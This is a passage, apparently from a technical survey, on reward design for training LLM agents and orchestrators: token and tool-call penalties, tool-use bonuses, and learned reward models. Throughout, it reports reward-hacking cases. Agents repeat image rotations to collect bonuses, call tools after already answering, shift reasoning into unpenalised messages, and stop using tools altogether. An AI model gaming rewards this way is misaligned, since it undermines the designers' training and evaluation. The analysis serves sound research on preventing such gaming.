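| Tokens counted | Three subagents | Four subagents |
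|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| All agents | 20,000 | 24,200 |
| Longest path | 12,000 | 12,200 |
| Average per agent | 5,000 | 4,840 |

Only a penalty on total tokens reflects most of the waste. A penalty on the average per agent falls when the orchestrator adds a useless subagent. A penalty on the orchestrator's tokens alone rewards it for delegating its thinking, whether or not a subagent can do it better.

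Counting the total creates other problems. With the invented DeepSeek settings, the deduction at effort 25 stops growing at 25,000 tokens. Nine agents writing 5,000 tokens each would total 45,000, so no single agent could reduce the deduction by writing less. A larger reference length would make the penalty effective for the team again but weaken it for an agent working alone. If the reference length grew with the number of agents, an orchestrator could increase its allowance by adding agents.

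Toggle's budget could discourage delegation. Suppose most correct rollouts early in training come from an orchestrator working alone with 20,000 tokens, and a few come from teams that use 90,000 in total. A budget at the 50th percentile would be 20,000 tokens. In the budget phase, once accuracy passed the threshold, every team rollout on that problem would get zero reward, even if the team had finished sooner. Moonshot trains its agent swarm with the same basic algorithm but doesn't say whether Toggle applies there, or which agents' tokens it would count. A budget that counted only tokens on the longest path would avoid this problem, though it would ignore waste elsewhere.

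A length penalty for teams also needs a rule for messages between agents. DeepSeek's penalty counts reasoning tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't specify how it would treat these messages. If they weren't penalized, an agent could avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into them. DeepSeek also gives teams a bonus for communicating, which would strengthen that incentive if it were combined with the penalty. DeepSeek describes its team reward without a length penalty and hasn't reported this problem, but anyone who adds one would risk it.

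Avalon's deadline limits how much agents can write to each other, but barely limits how much they can read. The clock counts reading at 15,000 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token message takes 20 seconds to write and less than a tenth of a second to read. Sent in full to eight teammates, it also takes up 8,000 tokens of their combined context. Zarov and colleagues let each agent choose whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all, which gives readers some control over how much context the posts take up.

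Avalon's agents can also read each other's full reasoning. If a teammate misreads a terse note and the team fails, training discourages the note along with everything else in the rollout. This creates some training pressure for the agents to stay understandable to one another, but none for them to stay understandable to people.

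## Tool-call penalties: OTC-PO and CARE-PO

Length penalties reduce how much an agent writes, but agents also spend time and money on searches, page visits and code runs. Each result stays in the agent's context, so the model has to process it again on every later turn. A tool-call penalty lowers the reward as the number of calls grows. All the training experiments in this section used single agents.

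### Why agents make unnecessary calls

When only the final answer earns a reward, an extra search might help and carries no penalty, so training does little to discourage it. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to examine 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools and many steps. In 82.8% of the attempts, the agent could have dropped at least one tool call or merged it with a neighbouring one, and 68% of all calls were removable. The 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models had similar rates, so the problem seems to come from training rather than a lack of ability.

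The next table shows the three kinds of waste the judge found in the 183 attempts with removable calls. One attempt can appear in several rows.

| Kind of waste | Share of these attempts | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful clues left unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one attempt, a link to the World Bank data that the agent needed appeared in six sets of results, but the agent never opened it and used up its 20 calls without answering. The table shows that the number of calls alone is a poor measure of how badly an attempt is going. It isn't evidence that repeating calls makes answers worse, because hard questions probably cause both repeated calls and wrong answers.

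Agents don't always learn to overuse tools. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use image tools, and the model's average number of calls fell from 0.63 to about 0.1 per question.

### Subtracting or multiplying

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each call. At 0.1 per call, a correct answer after 12 calls scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer with no calls. A penalty of 0.02 per call would fix this case by raising the correct answer's score to 0.76. But when every attempt at a question is wrong, even a small penalty gives positive advantages to the attempts with the fewest calls, so the model would learn to stop searching on the questions where it most needs help.

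Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, tried adding a term for efficiency to the reward for correctness. The model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the two instead:

$$R = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot c$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a scale that they set to 1. The efficiency factor $r_{\text{tool}}$ compares the number of calls in the attempt, *m*, with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question, *n*. When *n* is above zero, their formula simplifies to

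$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m + n}\right)$$

This equals 1 when *m* = *n* and falls towards zero as *m* grows. If the model has answered the question correctly without any calls, *n* is zero and the factor is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m + k}\right)$$

where *k* is the maximum number of calls, 4 for search and 3 for code. The next table compares the two kinds of penalty on a question where the best correct attempt used two calls.

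| Attempt | 0.1 subtracted per call | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 4 calls | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Correct, 12 calls | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 12 calls | −1.2 | 0 |

Because the tool-call term multiplies the correctness reward, a wrong answer earns nothing for using fewer calls. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the group provides no training signal, so it doesn't train the model to give up early.

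This protection weakens if the base reward includes a bonus for correct formatting. A wrong but well-formatted answer then earns some reward, and it earns more with fewer calls. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because it saves calls on attempts that fail anyway, but it also restores some of the incentive to give up.

### What OTC-PO saved

Wang and colleagues compared models trained with OTC-PO to the same models trained only for correct answers. Some runs used PPO, an older algorithm that compares a rollout's reward with a learned prediction instead of with the rewards of a group of rollouts. Without a group in which to find the fewest calls, these runs used the cosine formula for every question.

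| Model, test and algorithm | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with OTC-PO | Calls without penalty | Calls with OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, HotpotQA, PPO | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| 3B, Natural Questions, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, HotpotQA, GRPO | 31.2% | 36.5% | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| 7B, AIME 2024, GRPO | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
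| 7B, AIME 2025, GRPO | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The first four rows cover search questions, and the last two cover competition mathematics with a code tool. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the drop in the last row is a single problem. With PPO, the 7B search model kept its accuracy while the 3B model lost some. On five other sets of questions, the 7B model gained accuracy on all five and the 3B model lost a little on four. The penalty may not account for the whole reduction in searches, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary.

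The OTC-PO paper also reports that "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per call, rose by up to 215%. This measure is risky to optimise because it grows without limit as calls approach zero. A model that answers 10% of questions correctly with 0.01 calls per question scores 10, while the 7B model in the first row scores 0.43.

Other groups got mixed results with the same idea. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% relative drop in accuracy for OTC-PO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues had found the same drop with a model of that size, and in their test it amounted to one AIME problem. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which checks scientific claims against figures and tables, added OTC-PO's efficiency term to its reward. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks, calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per question, and answers became half as long.

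### A yardstick that moves with the model

OTC-PO measures efficiency against the model's own attempts. Ye and colleagues object that this standard shifts as the model changes. Wang and colleagues' GRPO version stores the lowest number of tool calls from earlier passes through the training data, so the standard can only become stricter.

A single lucky guess can lower *n*. Suppose a question normally takes three searches, but on one attempt the model guesses the answer without searching. From then on *n* is zero, and a correct attempt with three searches gets a reward of 0.59 instead of 1.

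Multiplication ranks every correct attempt above every wrong one, but it doesn't ensure that training favours the more accurate method. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when it searches three times and 50% of the time when it guesses. Searching earns an average reward of 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 and guessing earns 0.50, so training would favour guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy, but their proof is about an ideal model that answers everything correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where fewer searches mean lower accuracy.

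If guessing earns a higher reward than calling tools on enough questions, the model may stop calling tools altogether. As in Kimi's serial collapse, training then has no rollouts showing that the abandoned option would have been better.

### CARE-PO's fixed budget

CARE-PO sets a tool-call budget for each task before training and keeps it fixed. Ye and colleagues start with a successful attempt at the task from an existing dataset. A judge model reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence those steps must yield. The number of essential steps becomes the reference budget *B*. A second prompt checks that the steps fit together and that a real agent could complete the task with that many calls.

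The training set has 300 tasks. Their original solutions took 7 to 12 tool calls, and their budgets are 3 to 5 calls. If the judge sets a budget too high or too low, the error changes only how strongly training discourages an extra call. Between two attempts with the same result and evidence, the one with fewer calls always gets a higher reward.

The reward again multiplies two factors:

$$R = \left[c + (1 - c)\, b\, \text{Cov}\right] \cdot \left[1 + \lambda \tanh(\gamma (1 - u))\right]$$

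The first factor is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer it is partial credit, where Cov is the share of the listed evidence that appeared in the agent's tool results and *b* is the most that a wrong answer can earn here. The second factor depends on the cost *u*:

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

An exact repeat counts twice, once as a call and once as a repeat. Missing evidence also adds to the penalty, so finding only half of the evidence adds half a budget. These terms address the two kinds of waste with the highest error rates in the diagnosis.

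The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so with *λ* = 0.5 the second factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. It equals 1 when the cost is exactly one budget, and it changes fastest there. An agent that has already wasted many calls therefore loses little by making one more. A correct answer never earns less than half its reward.

Partial credit must never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. A wrong answer earns at most $b(1 + \lambda)$, with all the evidence and the highest efficiency factor. A correct answer earns at least $1 - \lambda$. Every correct answer therefore beats every wrong one if

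$$b(1 + \lambda) < 1 - \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad b < \frac{1 - \lambda}{1 + \lambda} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Ye and colleagues set *b* to at most 0.30, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.45 and a correct answer earns at least 0.50.

The formula also removes the advantage of not calling any tools. An agent that makes no calls finds no evidence, so its cost is 0/*B* + 1 = 1, the same as for an agent that uses its whole budget and finds everything. It earns 1.00 if its answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. In the earlier example, guessing still earns 0.50 on average. With a budget of four calls, three searches that find all the evidence earn about 0.8 × 1.12 = 0.90, so training favours searching.

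The drawback is that when the model can answer a question from memory, it gets a higher reward for making two calls to confirm the answer than for answering correctly straight away. This happens because the reward counts only evidence found in tool results. CARE-PO allows some unnecessary searching in order to discourage guessing.

### Effort tags and an added solution

Users can attach a low-effort or high-effort tag to a question. In training, the low tag sets *γ* to 1.5 and the high tag sets it to 0.67, so near the budget the penalty for an extra call is 2.25 times as large at low effort. Partial credit, by contrast, is highest at high effort. The next table uses a budget of four calls.

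| Attempt | Reward, low effort | Reward, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all evidence | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, no calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 6 different calls, all evidence | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Correct, 6 calls including 2 repeats, all evidence | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, all evidence | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 |

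DeepSeek compares answers only with others at the same effort level, while CARE-PO mixes low, high and untagged rollouts in one group. Mixing them widens the spread of scores, which makes tied groups rarer. The levels remain comparable because they all score 1.00 at one full budget.

Each group of eight rollouts also includes the dataset's original solution, scored with the same formula. This solution usually makes too many calls and scores below the group's average, in which case its negative advantage is set to zero so that training doesn't discourage it. Including it matters most when the model's own rollouts fail. If all eight make no calls and answer incorrectly, they all score 0 and would teach the model nothing on their own. An original solution with ten calls and a budget of four scores 0.55, which raises the mean to 0.06. Before any division by the spread, the eight failures then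 have an advantage of −0.06 and the solution has +0.49, so training moves the model back towards using tools.

### Results by model size

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on 165 GAIA questions, with three runs each. They also trained their own version of OTC-PO. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate and the average number of calls.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
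|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

CARE-PO reduced tool calls at every model size without a clear loss of accuracy. The high-effort tag led to more calls than the low-effort tag but improved accuracy only for the 9B model. It made no difference to accuracy at 4B, and at 27B the low-effort tag was more accurate.

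The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 300 tasks with a reward only for correct answers, so the gains in accuracy over the untrained models could come from training on the tasks rather than from the penalty. The savings in calls are more convincing, since the model learned which calls to drop. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained 9B model the low-effort tag, it dropped only 1.3 calls per question and lost 3.2 points. Training with the tag saved 4.8 calls and lost 0.4 points.

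More than half of the reduction in calls at 9B came from having fewer attempts that used all 20 calls. These fell from 15.6% to 1.4% of attempts at low effort, and almost all of them had ended in wrong answers. The judge classified 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats, 20% as returning nothing new, and 21% as necessary. The amount of text the model had to process fell by 67%, more than the number of calls, because the model rereads earlier results on every turn.

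The loss of necessary calls lowered the 9B model's accuracy on shorter questions. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of questions that mostly need two facts, and the 9B model lost accuracy on all four at both effort levels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 75.8% before training, 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. Across the four sets at low effort, it made only 23% as many calls as before training. The 27B and 4B models kept their accuracy and made 35% and 48% as many calls, respectively. At 9B, OTC-PO balanced accuracy and calls better than CARE-PO on all four sets. At 4B, OTC-PO did much worse, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

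The reward can favor a less accurate method even though every correct rollout scores higher than every wrong one. With a budget of four calls at low effort, a quick method that finds the evidence in two calls and is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of at least 0.79. A careful method that makes six calls and is right 95% of the time averages about 0.65.

### The collapse to no calls

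The 27B model trained with OTC-PO almost stopped using tools after step 300, when its average fell to 0.01 calls per rollout. Ye and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the model for their comparisons, so their tables make OTC-PO look better at this size than it was at the end of training. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, tool use collapsed again and the success rate on the training tasks also fell. With CARE-PO, tool use levelled off at about three calls per rollout over the same number of steps, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made no calls.

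This is consistent with the objection to a moving yardstick, but it doesn't establish the cause. CARE-PO differs from OTC-PO in its budget, evidence terms, partial credit, effort tags and added solution, and Ye and colleagues didn't test the fixed budget or the added solution separately. When they removed the extra penalty for missing evidence, accuracy stayed the same and calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0, with the whole increase coming from wrong attempts. But they ran this test on the 9B model, where OTC-PO didn't collapse either, so we can't tell from it which part of the design prevents the collapse.

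Another ablation kept the effort tags but used the same tool-call penalty at every effort level. Accuracy at high effort fell from 43.8% to 40.6%, even though the model made slightly more calls.

### Penalties on hard questions and early in training

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, published in June, raise another concern about OTC-PO. A strong penalty early in training could teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned to use them well. Their method, EAPO, weakens the penalty on questions that the model usually gets wrong:

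$$R' = \left[d + (1 - d)\, e^{-\beta (m - n)}\right] R$$

where *d* is the share of attempts that failed and *R* is the ordinary reward. Suppose a correct attempt makes two more calls than necessary and *β* is 1. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, it loses 76% of its reward. If only two succeed, it loses 11%. Since most questions are hard for an untrained model, the penalty starts out weak and grows as the model improves.

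Chen and colleagues also block tool use in at least two of the 16 rollouts. If every rollout called tools, the group wouldn't show whether the question needs them.

In their experiments, a moderate *β* gave the best accuracy and a very large one lowered it. All the values performed similarly for about the first 25 steps. The experiments did not test the claim about early penalties, because they did not compare a penalty that starts early with one that starts late. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) offers some related evidence from a model that can zoom in on images. The model's training normally forces a balance between answering with the tool and answering without it. Without that balance from the start, the model settled too early on answering without the tool and did worse on questions about fine detail.

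Penalties can also improve accuracy. Without EAPO's penalty, a 7B model made 3.5 tool calls per question on HotpotQA instead of 2.0, and its F1 score fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

Multiplication causes a new problem if the ordinary reward can be negative, because extra calls then make the penalty milder. EAPO gives −1 for a badly formatted attempt, and its formula multiplies that penalty too. If half the attempts fail and *β* is 1, a badly formatted attempt with two extra calls gets −0.57 instead of −1.

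### Bonuses for calling tools

Some models have the opposite problem and use tools too little. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, reports both problems in a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code. Without a bonus for tool calls, the model's early programs failed with errors, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned only in text. When each call earned a bonus, the model kept making calls until it ran out of context before answering, and accuracy fell.

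The team caps the bonus and then phases it out. A rollout with *n* valid calls gets a bonus of min(1, 0.1*n*), added to 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with ten or more calls therefore totals 0, less than the 1 for a correct answer with no calls. Without the cap, a wrong answer with 25 calls would total 1.5. The weight on the bonus falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps, much as Moonshot removes Kimi's bonuses for delegation. Until then, when every attempt is wrong, an attempt can still score higher by making pointless calls.

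A flat bonus for using a tool at least once doesn't reward additional calls, but a model can earn it with a single useless call. *S1-VL* (2026) gives this bonus a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a correct answer. WideSeek-R1 has a similar bonus.

*Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) rewards the use of particular tools. The model receives images that may be upside down or mirrored, and it earns a bonus for using the tool that corrects them. Some agents tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to collect the bonus. In one case the first rotation fixed the image and the later ones undid the correction, so the agent answered incorrectly.

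Guo and colleagues therefore penalise attempts that use more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, rotate an image that is already upright, or reach a correct answer by zooming in on the wrong place. Without these penalties, accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details, fell from 83.7% to 71.2%, below the original model's 74.6%. Removing the bonuses but keeping the penalties gave 78.5%. On a test that requires several tools in sequence, removing the bonuses lowered accuracy more, from 60.1% to 50.7%, compared with 55.9% without the penalties.

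The reward for using optional tools, such as increasing the contrast, depends on comparing attempts with and without them. If three of four attempts succeed with an optional tool and one of four succeeds without one, the successful attempts with the tool get a bonus based on the difference, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The bonus applies only when at most one attempt without the tool succeeds, so easy questions don't encourage extra calls.

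A bonus given only for correct answers can still reward useless calls, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the call helped. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested such a bonus on image questions in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. The next table gives results from some of their eleven tests and the simple average of all eleven.

| Test (score in %) | Answer reward only | With bonus on correct answers | Tool training first, then answers |
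|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated documents (DocVQA-RF) | 62.6 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| Visual search (VisualProbe) | 41.9 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
| Several objects (V*, cross-image) | 89.5 | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| One object, high resolution (HR-Bench 4K) | 92.2 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
| Average of eleven tests | 64.3 | 63.4 | 67.8 |

The bonus raised four scores and lowered seven. The model often wrote its answer first and called the tools afterwards, which satisfied the condition for the bonus without affecting the answer.

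The last column shows Dong and colleagues' own method. The model first learns to use each tool from known correct uses, such as the right area to enlarge. Training then rewards only the answer and its format, not tool calls. When they combined the same tool rewards with the answer reward in a single stage, the average was only 62.3%. This suggests that teaching a model how to use a tool works better than rewarding it for using one, at least where designers know what correct use looks like.

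### Calls made by subagents

None of these studies trained a team, so what follows is inference. As with tokens, the designer has to decide whose calls to count. Suppose an orchestrator can answer a question correctly either by making eight searches itself or by using a single call to delegate to three subagents, each of which makes five searches in parallel. The table applies OTC-PO's formula to each way of counting.

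| Calls counted | Working alone | Delegating | Reward alone | Reward delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's own | 8 | 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| All agents' | 8 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Longest path | 8 | 6 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If the penalty counts only the orchestrator's calls, delegating appears to use one-eighth as many calls, although the team as a whole makes twice as many. The orchestrator would learn to delegate even simple searches. Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot does, would not prevent this, because only the orchestrator's behavior has to change.

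Counting every agent's calls closes this loophole but could bring back serial collapse. Counting only calls on the longest path, like Kimi's critical steps, misses wasted calls on shorter parallel paths. To reduce both delay and waste, a designer could limit the longest path and add a small penalty for every call.

Calls also differ in the resources they use. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains an orchestrator to choose among tools and other models while balancing correctness, efficiency and user preferences. In such a system, a penalty based on the number of calls would treat a call to a calculator the same as a call to a large model that runs twenty searches of its own. *E³-Orch* avoids this by penalizing a decision for everything that follows from it. Avalon-M1's penalties for malformed and failed calls don't solve the problem, because they don't apply to calls that succeed but are useless.

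CARE-PO's terms would also need new rules. Two subagents that can't see each other's results may make the same search without either being at fault, so the penalty for a repeat should probably go to the orchestrator that gave them overlapping tasks. The evidence check would have to use the subagents' original search results. If it used only their reports, a subagent could raise the team's reward by naming the expected facts without having found them. The reference budgets come from single-agent solutions, so a team that checks several sources at once would often exceed them.

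EAPO's rollouts without tools would be easier to adapt. A designer could require the orchestrator to work alone in a few rollouts of each group, which would show whether the question needed a team. The other rollouts would keep delegation from disappearing, as long as some of them still used subagents.

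## Learned reward models: OrchRM and prover-verifier training

Tool-call penalties must be paired with a score for the answer, but a team has no answer to score until its subagents have finished. A learned reward model can provide a score earlier, for instance by predicting from the orchestrator's plan how well the plan will work. The prediction takes little compute, but it contains errors, and agents trained on it drift toward the outputs it overrates.

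### Fitting scores to pairs

Most reward models learn from pairs of outputs for the same task. Training adjusts the model until the output marked as better usually gets the higher score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$, into a probability that A is the better one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A was in fact better, the training loss for the pair is $-\log P$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the formula originally described games between many players, and it wasn't obvious that it would work for texts when most pairs are never compared. They proved a convergence rate for neural networks trained this way.

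Suppose plan A scores 1.5 and plan B scores 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being better. If A is labelled as better, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If B is labelled as better, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

Adding 10 to both scores in a comparison would change nothing, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to another score. This doesn't affect GRPO, because a constant shared by the whole group cancels out. The size of the gaps between scores still matters when a designer adds other reward terms. For example, a length penalty of at most 0.1 has almost no influence when the reward model's scores differ by 3.

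### Scoring a plan before running it

In *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (June 2026), Tsang, Zhao and colleagues introduced OrchRM, a reward model for orchestrators. They use intermediate products of multi-agent runs to form pairs of a winning and a losing orchestration without any hand labeling, then fit the model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Once trained, OrchRM scores an orchestration without running the subagents. It can do this because the orchestrator writes its full plan before any subagent starts, including the agents, their roles and who passes results to whom. Some faults are visible in the plan, such as an agent that needs a result no other agent sends it. Others, such as a search that finds nothing, appear only when the subagents run.

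The reward model saves tokens by scoring plans without running them. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a plan takes 2,000 tokens, scoring it takes 3,000 and running it takes 45,000. Comparing eight plans by running them all uses 376,000 tokens, while comparing them with the reward model uses 40,000. The second figure excludes the runs needed to build the training pairs.

Tsang and colleagues report that training with OrchRM used up to 10 times fewer tokens. They also used OrchRM after training to choose among several plans for the same question, which raised accuracy by up to 8%. The gains extended to mathematics, web research and questions that combine several facts. The paper is marked as work in progress.

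*OrchBench* (2026) also avoids running the subagents, but it scores plans with a fixed simulator instead of a learned model. The simulator uses 1.3% of the tokens of real runs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, so they account for about two thirds of the variation in quality.

Both approaches suit an orchestrator that designs the whole team at the start. If the orchestrator delegates in several rounds, as WideSeek-R1's does, a score for the opening plan can't cover the later decisions.

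### What the labels inherit from the runs

A label taken from a run reflects luck as well as the quality of the plan. Suppose plan A leads to a right answer 80% of the time and plan B 50% of the time, and each runs once. Half the time both succeed or both fail, so there is no usable label. A alone succeeds 40% of the time and B alone 10%, so one in five usable labels ranks the worse plan higher.

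With enough pairs, this averages out. A Bradley-Terry model that sees A win four times out of five learns a gap of log 4, or 1.39. That is exactly the difference between the two plans' log-odds of success:

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1.39$$

Errors that come from the subagents don't average out. If the subagents in the recorded runs were poor programmers, plans that delegated programming will have lost their comparisons, and the reward model will score such plans lower even after better subagents replace them. Missing tools and any mistakes in judging which run went better have the same effect. Because the method works "without human annotations", nobody has checked for these errors.

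*MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) fully describes how to build a similar dataset. An orchestrator designs a team, and the team answers a question. A second model, the Refiner, reads the record of the run and may change the design, for example by adding an agent or rewriting a role. The revised team then answers the same question. Lin and colleagues collected sixteen before-and-after pairs for each of 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents.

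To reduce the effect of luck, they total the scores of the sixteen original teams and of the sixteen revised teams. They keep a question only if the totals differ by at least 2 points and by at least 25% of the smaller total. Totals of 6 and 9 pass, but 10 and 12 fail because the difference is only 20% of 10. This leaves 2,063 questions. They then drop ties, near-duplicates and every pair whose result contradicts its question's totals, which leaves 8,223 pairs.

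Dropping the contradictory pairs is questionable. Each of the sixteen pairs has a different design and a different revision, so a pair that goes against the trend may reflect chance or a revision that made the design worse. The filter removes both kinds. It also leaves each question with winners that are all originals or all revisions. If revisions won on most questions, a reward model could score well by recognising the Refiner's edits, without learning what makes a plan good.

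### Reading the plan or reading the run

Lin and colleagues trained their own reward model, MAS-JudgeRM, on these pairs and compared it with OrchRM. For each question, one generator produced sixteen team designs, and each method chose one. The table also includes general language models prompted to judge the designs.

| How the design was chosen | What the chooser read | HotpotQA (%) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) |
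|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | – | 53.0 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote | Sixteen answers | 55.5 | 11.9 |
| Skywork-V2, a general reward model | Designs | 55.0 | 10.7 |
| OrchRM | Designs | 55.5 | 10.1 |
| MAS-JudgeRM | Designs | 57.5 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.8, prompted | Designs | 58.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | Designs and runs | 60.0 | 20.8 |
| MAS-JudgeRM | Designs and runs | 60.0 | 22.6 |
| Perfect choice | – | 77.0 | 26.8 |

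OrchRM added about 2.5 points on each test, well short of the 8% reported in its own paper, and did no better than a reward model with no special training on orchestration. But the tests were small. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, OrchRM trailed the majority vote by three questions out of 168. Lin and colleagues were also testing OrchRM as a competitor to their own model, which they trained on HotpotQA questions.

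Matching the accuracy of a majority vote is a good result for OrchRM if running the teams takes most of the compute. A majority vote requires running all sixteen teams, whereas OrchRM can pick one design and run only that team.

Still, reading the runs made a much larger difference than any change of reward model. On BrowseComp-Plus, it doubled MAS-JudgeRM's accuracy, to 38 of the 45 questions that at least one of the sixteen teams got right. Reading the runs took about four times as many tokens, on top of those the teams used to produce them. For hard research, the plan seems to leave out much of what separates a good attempt from a bad one.

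### Scoring individual tool calls

A reward model can also score parts of a run. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents. In one of its examples, an agent asked to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather sensibly searches for the father first, but then gives the father's name as the answer. An outcome reward would discourage the search along with the wrong answer.

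DeepSeek-R1 generated the training data by answering questions with a search tool and then grading each of its own calls. A call gets 1 if it was both necessary for progress and well executed, and 0 otherwise. Because each label scores a single call rather than comparing two, the reward model learns to predict the probability of a 1, using the standard binary classification loss. Ten thousand labelled runs were enough. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did best, while a 7-billion-parameter model may have overfitted.

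Using these scores in GRPO led to reward hacking at first. When Ma and colleagues compared every call with the group average, the agent learned to make fewer calls to avoid low scores. They fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. This plausibly helps because later calls are less often necessary. If first calls average 0.9 and third calls 0.5, a typical third call falls below the overall average, so training discourages it. When compared only with other third calls, it is average and gets no penalty.

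In GRPO, the call scores have a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the final answer. Across seven sets of questions, they raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the model and the training algorithm. The gain was consistent but modest, given that it requires an extra model. *ToolRM* (2025), which scores sequences of tool calls by their outcome, expresses caution about step-by-step reward models and cites failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1's developers.

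In a team, the label "necessary" would be harder to assign, since a search may be useful only because a teammate hasn't made it yet. *MAS-Gate* (2026) scores whole agents instead. Fixed models estimate each agent's impact on the run, and the orchestrator's reward combines the average of these estimates with the correctness of the answer. Training with this reward produced a better orchestrator than training with correctness alone. But an orchestrator could raise the average by leaving out a useful agent that scores below it.

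### How far a score can be trusted

Choosing outputs by a reward model's score favours good outputs, but also outputs the model overrates. As selection gets stricter, overrating accounts for more of the score, and eventually true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops.

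Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

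They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The fitted curves for true quality are

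$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *α* describes the early gain and *β* how quickly the errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

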